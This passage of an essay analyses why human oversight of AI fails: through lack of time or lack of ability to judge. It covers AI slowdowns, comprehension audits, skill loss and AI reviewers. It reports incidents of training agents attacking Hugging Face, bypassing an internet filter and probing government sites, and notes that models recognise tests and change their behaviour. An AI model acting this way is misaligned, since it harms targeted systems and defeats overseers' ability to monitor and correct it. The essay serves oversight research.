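| Halt at a fixed level | Can catch up | Still grows if people use existing models more | Stays where it is, unless people find better ways to judge |

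Companies can also slow releases without slowing research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that, after Amodei's call in September 2026, Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This would give legislators more time to prepare for what the public will eventually use. It would not prevent accidents inside the companies, such as the one in July, when agents in an internal test attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders would also learn less about a model they couldn't use.

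### Ten times more time

Suppose an agency needs verdicts that are right 90% of the time, and its reviewers have two hours for each piece of AI output. They judge two kinds of output, A and B:

| | Accuracy after 2 hours | Accuracy after 20 hours | Highest accuracy with more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 60% | 92% | At least 92% |
| Output B | 60% | 65% | 65% |

Giving reviewers ten times as long fixes the problem in A, which suffers from a speed mismatch, but makes almost no difference to B. If half of 100 B outputs are faulty, and reviewers are equally likely to misjudge good and bad ones, they approve about 20 faulty outputs if they spend two hours on each output, and 17 or 18 if they spend 20.

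Even A needs more than a later deadline. If 40 outputs arrive each week, spending two hours on each takes 80 hours, or two full-time reviewers. Spending twenty hours on each takes 800 hours, or twenty reviewers. If an agency with two reviewers gets ten more weeks to answer but still receives 40 outputs a week, it gains almost nothing, because its reviewers have no more working hours per output. A slowdown is enough for A only if it cuts the number of outputs to four a week or gives the agency time to hire 18 more reviewers.

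Asking more people to judge B would help the agency little if reviewers level off at 65% accuracy because they all lack the same piece of knowledge, since they will tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of 17 reviewers with 65% accuracy would be right 90% of the time.

### Stopping in time

The example treats the accuracy ceiling as fixed, which makes the case against slowing down look stronger than it is. The ceiling may fall as models improve, because stronger models can produce work that is harder to judge. Suppose the ceiling starts at 95% and falls by one point with each doubling, while the task requires 90%. It reaches 90% after five doublings, which takes 20 months at a four-month doubling time and 40 months at an eight-month one. If developers halt after four doublings, the ceiling stays at 91%, and overseers can still judge accurately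 enough for as long as the halt lasts.

Slowing down can postpone or even prevent loss of evaluability, but it can't reverse it. If developers halt after seven doublings, the ceiling stays at 88% until they withdraw the newest models or somebody finds a better way to judge them.

Nobody knows where the fifth doubling is in real life. To find it, overseers would have to notice that their verdicts were getting worse, which is hard when nobody knows the right answers. A cautious society would therefore stop well before it had proof that it needed to. It would lose more by stopping early if the danger turned out to be small.

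One way to make the pace depend on evidence is to require a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, before a company may go further. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, lists this among several ways to slow AI down. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (August 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, finds it the most interesting of them but harder to put into practice.

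The value of requiring safety cases depends on how well reviewers can judge them. Reviewers who are right 65% of the time will accept three or four of every ten unsound cases. If they instead reject every case they can't confirm, they will also reject many sound ones, and the requirement will in effect halt anything that resembles output B. That may be the right result for a system that could do irreversible damage.

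### Using the time to get better at judging

People who want a slowdown usually expect overseers to do more with the time than reread the same output. Mowshowitz reports that Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026, would like to use it for much better interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. Thomas also wants well-funded independent auditors who get a lot of practice, a better science of how AI behaviour develops, and thorough outside investigations of individual incidents.

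Work of this kind could repair B. Suppose that during a one-year slowdown researchers build a tool that raises the ceiling for B from 65% to 93%. With enough hours, reviewers can then reach the 90% they need. The slowdown helps only because researchers use it to build the tool, since waiting alone would leave the ceiling at 65%. Training people can also raise the ceiling, as it apparently did for the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves.

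The researchers might have built the same tool without a slowdown, but by the time they finished, AI systems might have been producing a new kind of output that the tool couldn't handle. In that case, AI development is outpacing research on how to judge it. Slowing AI down can repair that speed mismatch, even though it doesn't make any reviewer more accurate. For people who worry mainly about evaluability, this seems to be the best argument for a slowdown.

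It also makes the argument depend on the research. Waiting is certain to cause harm, but it is much less certain what the research will find. Amodei, who supports a slowdown, illustrates the harm with his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Someone also has to judge whether the new tool works. Suppose the agency wants to be 95% sure that the tool is right more than 90% of the time. It could test the tool on 29 outputs and accept it only if it gets all of them right, because a tool that is right exactly 90% of the time would pass only about 4.7% of the time ($0.9^{29}$). But the agency would need 29 examples of output B with known answers, and nobody can reliably judge output B.

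Researchers can get around this by planting faults themselves, so that they know where the faults are. But a tool that finds planted faults may still miss accidental ones, as happened with the detector Wen and colleagues tried. The agency could also wait to see which outputs cause trouble later, if the trouble is visible and not too serious. A tool that points out faults people can confirm is easier to trust than one that gives only a verdict.

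Some people who want more time expect AI to do much of this research. In *The Curve Bends You* (October 2026), Mowshowitz says the companies' apparent plan is to fix the known problems of today's models and then have those models work out how to align later ones. He says AI is advancing so fast that the companies fear they can't finish even the first step, and that slowing down would let them try. He thinks the plan is close to the worst possible, because alignment is among the hardest things for an AI to get right even if it means well, and later systems would amplify its mistakes. Extra time would not help much if nobody could tell whether the AI's research was correct.

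### The argument about takeoff speeds

Wentworth and his readers argued in 2022 about whether extra time helps at all. Many people expect alignment to be easier in a "slow takeoff", where AI takes years rather than days to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because engineers would have time to find and fix problems. Wentworth disagreed in a post about air conditioners, which can sell well for years despite a fault that most buyers never notice. He said that anyone who claims a slow takeoff makes alignment much easier would have to argue that people would find every fatal problem if they had enough time.

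One reader replied that he needed only a much weaker claim, that the extra time is worth having as long as there is some chance it will reveal the last fatal problem.

The gap between these positions can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose there are ten fatal problems, and extra time gives people an independent 90% chance of finding each one. The probability of finding all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If even one is impossible to find, the probability is zero. Wentworth thought it would take a miracle for none to be impossible to find. But someone who gives that miracle a one-in-five chance should still expect extra time to save everyone in 7% of cases (a fifth of 35%). That is far less than optimists about a slow takeoff hope for, but still a lot given the stakes.

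Wentworth's claim was narrower than it first looked, covering only problems that people can't find by building AI systems and watching what goes wrong. He believed that good enough mathematical tools for understanding the inside of an AI could reveal all the problems, and he agreed that more time would help people develop those tools. But he thought more time to experiment with weak AI systems was nearly worthless, since researchers could learn about as much from other goal-directed systems that already exist.

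The reader suggested that researchers could use such experiments to convince their colleagues to take problems seriously by demonstrating them, to test proposed solutions, and to get AI to help with alignment research. Wentworth answered that demonstrations and tests work only when the failures are visible. He also expected AI to become capable of the hard parts of alignment research at about the same time as it became capable of explosive self-improvement, which would be too late for it to help. The reader replied that an AI that could do half of both kinds of work might help before then, and that a leading company could choose to use it for alignment.

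So they agreed that time for theory is valuable and disagreed about experiments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sides with the reader, but only for today's AI. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, a halt at too low a level of capability would also have delayed the research people need to judge stronger systems.

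The Hugging Face attack offers some evidence for both sides. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had been training models for months while the models had access to a shared message board, and it learned of this only after the attack. As Wentworth would have expected, months of experience had not revealed the problem. But once the problem caused visible damage, people investigated and learned a good deal, and the damage was small enough to leave them time to act. We can't tell from this incident whether a more capable system would also give itself away at an early, harmless stage.

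Tang is more hopeful. The "basic assumption" of Tang's current work is that two problems can be solved "well within the slow takeoff we are currently in". One is keeping AI's incentives continuously aligned. The other is contextual integrity, which roughly means that information flows only in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. Tang asks only for "good enough" solutions, and adds from experience of the pandemic that societies can wake up quickly once a specific large-scale harm has occurred.

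This assumption covers both failures, since it requires the takeoff to stay slow enough and the problem to be one that people can solve in the time available. Amodei's essay casts doubt on the slow takeoff, since he says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. Whether people can solve the problem is harder to test. Taiwan's success against fraudulent advertisements is evidence that they can only for harms they can recognise, because people can't respond to harms they can't recognise, however much time they have.

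### What people want the extra time for

More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which asked the government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, see three claims behind it: companies are close to automating AI research completely, doing so would be seriously dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. They support preparing that option now, with measures that would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated.

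Many supporters are more worried about a coming acceleration than about today's pace. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects that once AI does all the work of building AI, models will improve as much in a day as they recently did in three to six months. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate still "much faster than even today's rate".

A slowdown like Ball's could prevent a disaster and still leave laws further behind than they are now. Suppose the doubling time would otherwise fall to one month, and pacing keeps it at two. That allows 20 doublings over 40 months, a factor of about a million, compared with 1,024 at a four-month doubling time. Governments would need much faster procedures even if pacing worked as its supporters hope.

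Some arguments for slowing down concern only speed. *We Should Slow Down*, a short blog post in support of the letter, warns that rapid change will strain already fragile social institutions and calls for time to adapt. It does not question whether people will be able to tell good AI output from bad.

Amodei used to think mainly about speed too. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he compared AI progress to a bus that people can steer but not stop. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. By September, he thought faster institutions would not be enough and AI companies also had to slow down, because AI that builds AI could outrun people's ability "to understand and control" it.

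He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it to advance alignment. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. If the critical level is 12 months away at a four-month doubling time, it is three doublings away. Gaining even one year would then require a large slowdown, to a doubling time of eight months, and gaining two would require a doubling time of a year.

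The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists four ways Amodei wants to use the time, and each would affect oversight differently. "Operational excellence" mostly means carrying out known safeguards properly, so it needs time and care more than new knowledge. More testing of models helps with output like A, but it helps with output like B only if researchers invent better tests. Interpretability research could raise the accuracy ceiling directly. Alignment research could make bad output rarer, which would help even if reviewers got no better at spotting it, though somebody would still have to check that the research had worked. Amodei also wants more time for public deliberation, which would help assemblies and parliaments keep up.

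A limit on the speed of AI also needs a way to measure that speed. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast from September 2026, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (December 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people can keep control of AI only by capping its rate of progress, but doesn't know a good way to set the cap. METR's time horizon isn't currently a suitable measure, because METR considers it unreliable for the strongest models. Regulators could instead limit computing power, which is easier to measure, but better algorithms would let companies get more from the same computers.

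Even a good measure would need governments to agree on it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei himself doesn't want American companies to slow down while Chinese ones don't, according to The Indian Express. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

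In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible American law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people in the process, and pace frontier development more generally. Amodei still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

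### Letting outsiders in

The outside evaluators could help without any slowdown. Under Amodei's plan, they would work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its own employees, and check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this in September and had begun working with such evaluators by November.

Outsiders often can't judge an AI system because they see only what the company shows them. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, cites this line to support her view that a long report can still be incomplete. A regulator reading such a report is much like the judges who had to decide about a story they couldn't see. Letting evaluators read the company's records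 could raise their accuracy ceiling within weeks, with no new science.

This works only for what somebody at the company already knows or could find out from its records. It also depends on how much the evaluators get to see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), Mowshowitz praises both Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says neither has given them the full access it promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

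### When is it safe to resume?

The companies have already tried pausing. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In reinforcement learning, models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. OpenAI added in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

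These pauses gave engineers time to fix weaknesses they knew about. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI resumed its largest run, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). OpenAI noticed and stopped the training run, so its monitoring worked to some extent, but the summer repairs had left at least one way around the restrictions.

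OpenAI then paused training again, and this time it said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026).

That is a better rule than waiting a fixed number of weeks, because the pause can last as long as the repairs take. But it requires more judgement, because someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and here the company decides while losing money from the wait. If its engineers can judge safeguards only as well as the reviewers judged output B, they may be sincerely confident and still wrong. A longer pause would not correct them unless it also gave them better tests.

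Earlier promises to stop had the same weakness, because each would take effect only after someone had recognised the danger. In a letter of August 2026, which Mowshowitz reprints, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded three companies of these promises. Meta had promised in 2025 to stop development if it assessed a model as critically risky and could not reduce the risk. OpenAI had promised the same year to halt if a model reached a "critical" threshold without strong safeguards. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

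Amodei made another promise of this kind in November, when he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why he expects to find out if that is true. A company could partly answer this objection by publishing in advance which test results would make it stop and letting outsiders run the tests. That would still leave dangers that no existing test can detect, and a company that has found no sign of danger will see no reason to stop.

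## What happens when AI does the reviewing?

A company that can't keep up with the output of its AI systems can have another AI check the work, which is easier than slowing the systems down. The software firm that He and colleagues studied did this, and by April 2026 automated tools were reviewing more of its code changes than people were. This is a sensible response to a shortage of time, but it can leave people unable to judge the work even if they had the time.

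In the invented licensing office, 130 applications arrive each day and officials can check 100. Suppose the office buys an AI reviewer that reads every application and writes half a page on each. The officials can easily read 130 half-pages a day, so the backlog stops growing. But if 13 of the applications are faulty and the AI overlooks three of them, its reports on those three will show no problems. Officials could spend much longer on the reports and still not find the faults.

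At this stage the officials can still judge any application they open, and the AI may even improve their verdicts by pointing out faults they would have missed. The office therefore still has a speed mismatch, even though the queue is gone. The mismatch becomes a loss of evaluability once officials can't judge an application even after opening it, either because applications have become too hard to follow or because the officials no longer have the skill.

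Many people will stop opening applications well before that. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system failed, even though they had the information to catch the problem.

### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to describe what changes when AI takes over such work. It looks at companies that use AI to develop more AI, and defines people's oversight of this process as the extent to which they understand it and use that understanding to control it. The *oversight gap* is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much people achieve. *Oversight capacity* is how much they could achieve, given their expertise, staff and tools. A company with plenty of capacity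 can still have a wide gap if it is careless or wants to save money.

Chan and colleagues list many ways in which automation could widen or narrow the gap. Most of them concern either time or understanding:

| | Time | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Widens the gap | AI produces more code, experiments and decisions to review. Companies employ fewer researchers who could review them. Rapid progress makes people hurry. | Results become harder to follow, for instance because they use new mathematics. AI's errors may be harder to notice. People who do less of the work lose their detailed knowledge of it. |
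| Narrows the gap | AI does routine tasks, which leaves researchers more time for oversight. AI can monitor other AI continuously. | AI systems leave logs and written reasoning that people can inspect. AI tools may find faults that people miss. |

A few causes involve neither speed mismatch nor loss of evaluability. Even when nothing else has changed, the process needs more oversight if AI makes more mistakes than people do or if each decision matters more, and less oversight if AI makes fewer mistakes.

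The same decision can reduce the speed mismatch while making the AI's work harder to evaluate. A researcher who hands her programming to an AI has more time to check its work, but she stops learning how the program fits together. A company that counted only her hours of review would conclude that oversight had improved. She may also use the extra time to develop AI faster instead of reviewing its work.

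Chan and colleagues' most hopeful comparison is between AI tools and modern programming languages. Programmers write instructions that are fairly easy to read, and a program called a compiler translates them into machine code. Hardly any programmers still read the machine code, and as a result they can build more complex software. But a compiler follows fixed rules, and the language defines what each instruction should do. An AI given a request in ordinary English has to guess much of what the person wants, so somebody still has to check whether it guessed right.

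### Too much to read

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises and approves the result. They point out that a person can do that without understanding the result.

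To see whether reviewers are paying less attention, the researchers examined 2,135 public software projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before AI coding agents were widely used, with the nine months to June 2026. The projects merged about 54,000 pull requests in the first quarter of 2024 and 162,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The researchers also looked for traces left by AI tools, such as a note that Claude Code wrote a change, and found them in 17% of pull requests by the end. Many tools leave no trace, so the true share is higher.

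The typical regular contributor submitted about 6,300 lines of code a quarter in early 2024 and 17,700 in the spring of 2026. Human review changed as follows:

| | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with no trace of AI that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% |
| Pull requests with traces of AI that a person reviewed | – | 71% |
| Pull requests from very high-volume accounts that a person reviewed | 49% | 20% |
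| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines, no trace of AI | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines, traces of AI | – | 1.4 |

People still reviewed most ordinary pull requests, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line. The steepest fall in the table, for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, is less certain because the share was still 44% in June 2026 in projects that were active throughout. The researchers also selected these accounts by volume alone, so some may not use AI.

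The drop in comments per line partly reflects longer pull requests. In early 2024, the average reviewed pull request had about 370 lines and received 1.5 comments. By June 2026, the average one with no trace of AI had about 600 lines and received 1.1 comments, so comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which people seldom have reason to comment on.

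These figures support the claim that volume is straining human review, but they can't show that volume becomes a problem before difficulty does, because the researchers didn't measure how hard the code was to understand. The researchers also warn that their figures are only a rough guide to comprehension, since a reviewer may understand a change and have nothing to say about it. Public projects may also differ from the private work of companies like OpenAI, which worries the researchers most.

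### Testing whether people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. Independent auditors would spend months inside an AI company with access to its code, documents and plans. They would choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a new way of training a model, partly at random and partly from areas where people seemed to have stopped paying attention. After studying it in secret, they would call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, so that nobody had time to prepare.

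The meeting would resemble a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. Contributors could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them would have to give an adequate explanation. The auditors would expect them to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the reasons for their choices, and to know the results well. The auditors would not expect anyone to explain AI model behaviour that the rest of the industry can't explain either.

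If the team fails, the company may not release anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors verify that somebody understands it. The restriction stays in force during an appeal. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses permission to release and has to withdraw the affected systems. Individuals face no punishment, since people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to hide what they don't know.

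This rule slows development to the speed at which people can understand it. It only requires someone to notice that a team can't explain its own work, whereas the companies' earlier promises to stop required someone to recognise a danger.

The auditors can't examine everything, so they rely on sampling. If a share $p$ of contributions would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

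$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a quarter of cases would fail an audit, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in 20 would fail, it takes 90. Audits are therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding one dangerous exception.

In an invented example, which Claude Fable drafted and the researchers edited, a team has built a program that tries out many versions of a model and passes the best one on to other teams. The team leader describes the program fluently. When an auditor asks about test runs that stop early, he says the program excludes them. But when the auditor asks to see where, it turns out the program fills in their missing scores with typical ones, so an unfinished run could win. A person has reviewed every change, and all the usual indicators look healthy.

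In another invented example, an engineer passes despite a flawed analysis because she understands what she did and can discuss its weaknesses. So a pass shows that people understand their work, but the work may still be wrong.

Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried the audit at a leading AI company. They suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. They admit that a pilot with no failures would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the staff understood everything or that the audit didn't work. And if work is too hard for any human to understand, a team would fail every audit of it, and the company would have to give up either the work or the rule.

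### Losing the skill to judge

People can also lose the ability to judge work that hasn't become harder. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this happens in industrial plants, where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches for problems. Operators' skills fade from disuse, but they have to take over when something unusual happens, which demands more skill than routine work. The first operators manage because they used to run the plant by hand. Later operators lack that experience, and classroom lessons can't replace the practice of acting on the process and seeing what happens.

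Bainbridge also thought that watching was harder than it sounds. Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. A computer may also decide faster and weigh more factors than the operator can, so he can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant uses a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, he has little basis for overruling it. Bainbridge calls this monitoring role "an impossible task". At one plant, the operators switched the process back to manual at night unless managers were there, which must have kept them in practice.

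Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested part of this argument in a randomised trial run through an Anthropic research programme. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could ask an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that was able to write the full solution. Then they all took a 27-point quiz without AI.

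The group with AI averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the total, though the paper gives the difference as 17%. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* gives averages of around 50% and 65%, based on the paper's chart, which fits the 15% figure. People with AI were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an overseer most needs. One likely reason is that the typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to solve them, compared with one error for the typical person with AI.

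The results also depended on how people used the assistant:

| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find or fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
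| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who tried to understand the code did about as well as those without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn.

The trial lasted about an hour, covered one library, and paid participants the same however much they learned. It shows people failing to gain a skill, which supports what Bainbridge said about later generations, but it doesn't test whether experienced people lose skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across learning experiments, in which AI can improve people's immediate results while their later unaided performance stays flat or gets worse. The paper adds that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding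 learning on a large scale.

Researchers may soon find it hard to recruit a comparison group that doesn't use AI. In two pilot studies by Shen and Tamkin, between a quarter and about a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

An institution also can't tell from finished work who still has the skill to judge it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming contest website from 2018 to 2025. Two programmers can produce the same work with AI even though one uses it to practise and the other to avoid practising. The data suggest that supervised contests that ban AI admit the first kind of programmer and exclude the second.

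In this way, a shortage of time can lead to a loss of ability. Suppose a tenth of the licensing officials leave each year. Seven years after the AI reviewer arrives, about half of the staff will never have judged an application alone. If the office then switched the AI off and gave everyone unlimited time, many of these newer officials would still judge worse than their predecessors did. A slowdown would help only if they used it to learn the job, preferably while some experienced officials were still there to teach it.

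The World Economic Forum piece suggests that people who oversee AI should regularly work without it, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. Bainbridge likewise suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Both proposals use up some of the time that automation saves.

### The case for AI reviewers

The silent approvals at the firm in He and colleagues' study suggest that people aren't always good reviewers either, so an imperfect AI reviewer could still do better than a tired official with 40 applications left to read.

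An AI reviewer is also easier to test than a person. Chan and colleagues propose that companies instruct an AI to sabotage research inside a closed copy of their systems, then count how many attempts their oversight catches. If an AI reviewer finds 180 of 200 planted faults, its users know it catches about 90% of faults of that kind, and they can repeat the test in an afternoon whenever the supplier changes the model. Chan and colleagues also want companies to keep records of real faults, including who or what reviewed the work and how long each fault went unnoticed.

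Comparing two reviewers' findings can help estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose one finds 40 faults in a large program, another finds 30, and 20 faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, its 30 imply a total of about 60. The two lists contain 50 different faults, so about ten remain. This assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes. If there are another 40 faults that neither can recognise, the lists will be the same and the estimate will still be 60.

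Users can also require an AI reviewer to make only claims they can check, for example by supplying an input that makes the program crash or the two pages of an application that contradict each other. An official can then confirm the fault in a minute, much as judges in the debate experiments could rely on marked quotations. Users would still need to test the reviewer with planted faults to learn how many it leaves out.

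Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone proves it adequate. That is a stricter standard than anyone applies to human reviewers, but there is a reason for it. Ten officials will tend to overlook different things, whereas a single AI reviewer may overlook the same thing in every application it reads. An applicant who discovers that blind spot can exploit it repeatedly.

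### Work that nobody can mark

An AI reviewer's test results carry over well to work that people could mark if they had time. If officials check a random sample of applications, the ones they haven't read will be much like the ones they have. It is harder to say how well the results carry over to work that nobody knows how to mark.

People can test an AI reviewer by planting faults, even in work they can't follow themselves. For example, mathematicians could change a plus sign to a minus in a 500-page AI-written proof that none of them can follow, and see whether the reviewer notices. But people can plant only the kinds of fault they can think of, so a reviewer that spots every altered sign may still miss a mistaken idea that runs through the whole proof. Bainbridge made the same point about training operators on simulators, which can't reproduce unknown faults.

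The reviewer also has to behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. Chan and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. The reviewer should also make different mistakes from the AI that did the work, which is unlikely if both are copies of the same model. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says staff there now have little choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read what another has produced.

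Researchers can get some evidence by testing the AI reviewer on work that people can still mark, and gradually making that work harder. If the reviewer catches 90% of faults at every level of difficulty, they have some reason to trust it at the next level. They have much less reason if its success rate drops from 95% to 90% and then to 80%. Either way, researchers are guessing how it will perform at the first level that nobody can mark.

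For work that people can still judge, an office could keep its officials in practice and test its AI reviewer by having them judge ten applications a day without seeing the AI's reports, then comparing the verdicts. Getting a precise result would take a long time. If a tenth of applications are faulty, the officials will see about 20 faulty ones in 20 working days. If the AI caught 18 of those, its true success rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. After 240 working days and about 240 faulty applications, a measured rate of 90% would narrow that range to roughly 86% to 93%. By then, the supplier may well have replaced the model, and the officials would have to start counting again.

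## Why are the two failures confused, and how can one tell which is at work?

An institution that is failing to oversee AI could hire more reviewers, ask for a delay, or pay for research on better tools. The right remedy depends on whether its people lack time or the ability to judge. Much of the writing on AI treats these as the same problem.

Tang's talk combines the two failures in one paragraph. After saying that AI may become a thousand or even ten thousand times faster than people, Tang explains why traditional ethics will struggle "at that speed". Ethics that judges actions by their results will struggle because when an AI "optimises far beyond our comprehension, we cannot intervene before unintended consequences cascade". Ethics based on rules will struggle because an AI that interprets rules thousands of times faster than people will depart from the spirit of the rules in ways people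 "can neither foresee nor correct".

People who don't understand an AI won't necessarily act too late, and people who are slower than an AI won't necessarily fail to foresee what it does. Someone who can't understand a plan gains little from the power to stop it at any moment, because they don't know whether they should. And an AI might find 1,000 loopholes in a tax code overnight, all of which a tax lawyer would recognise within an hour.

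The slip does limited damage to Tang's proposals, because they address both problems. In a reply to a reader, Tang mentions caps on each system's scope, budget and latency (presumably how fast it may act). An AI system that looks after one river is easier to judge than one that manages a national economy, and capping its speed gives people time to judge it. But Tang also praises a feature of the social network X in which AI drafts notes that add context to posts and people rate and refine them, so that "AI provides speed and humans provide judgement". This works only if people can tell good notes from bad ones.

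### One term for two problems

Researchers have used the term "scalable oversight" for both failures. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) uses it for a shortage of time. Ideally, a robot that cleans an office should satisfy a user who has spent a few hours inspecting its work. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so developers reward signs of success that are quicker to check, such as a floor with no visible dirt, and the robot may learn to hide the dirt. The paper suggests combining a few thorough inspections with many quick ones. This assumes that a thorough inspection gives the right answer.

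Six years later, Bowman and colleagues used the term for supervising AI that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. A supervisor might inspect such a system's work for a few hours or a few months and still misjudge it.

Other texts use both meanings at once. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, discusses the high cost of frequent human evaluation under the same heading as AI systems that surpass human expertise. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) says in a single sentence that people can't monitor every action of an AI because it operates too fast or in ways too complex for them to understand. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) first mentions "fast and complex computations" and, a paragraph later, tasks too complex for people to verify directly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* defines scalable oversight as weaker AI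 systems supervising stronger ones, which describes a remedy but doesn't specify the problem it should solve.

A newer concept has the same weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a "capability-control gap"

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

where $C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for what AI systems can do and $C_{\text{control}}$ for people's combined capacity to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. They acknowledge that nobody has an agreed scale for either quantity and treat the formula as shorthand. Even a perfect scale would hide something important, though. A country with excellent evaluators but no power to stop an AI system could have the same gap as a country with an instant off switch and no evaluators. Each would need what the other has.

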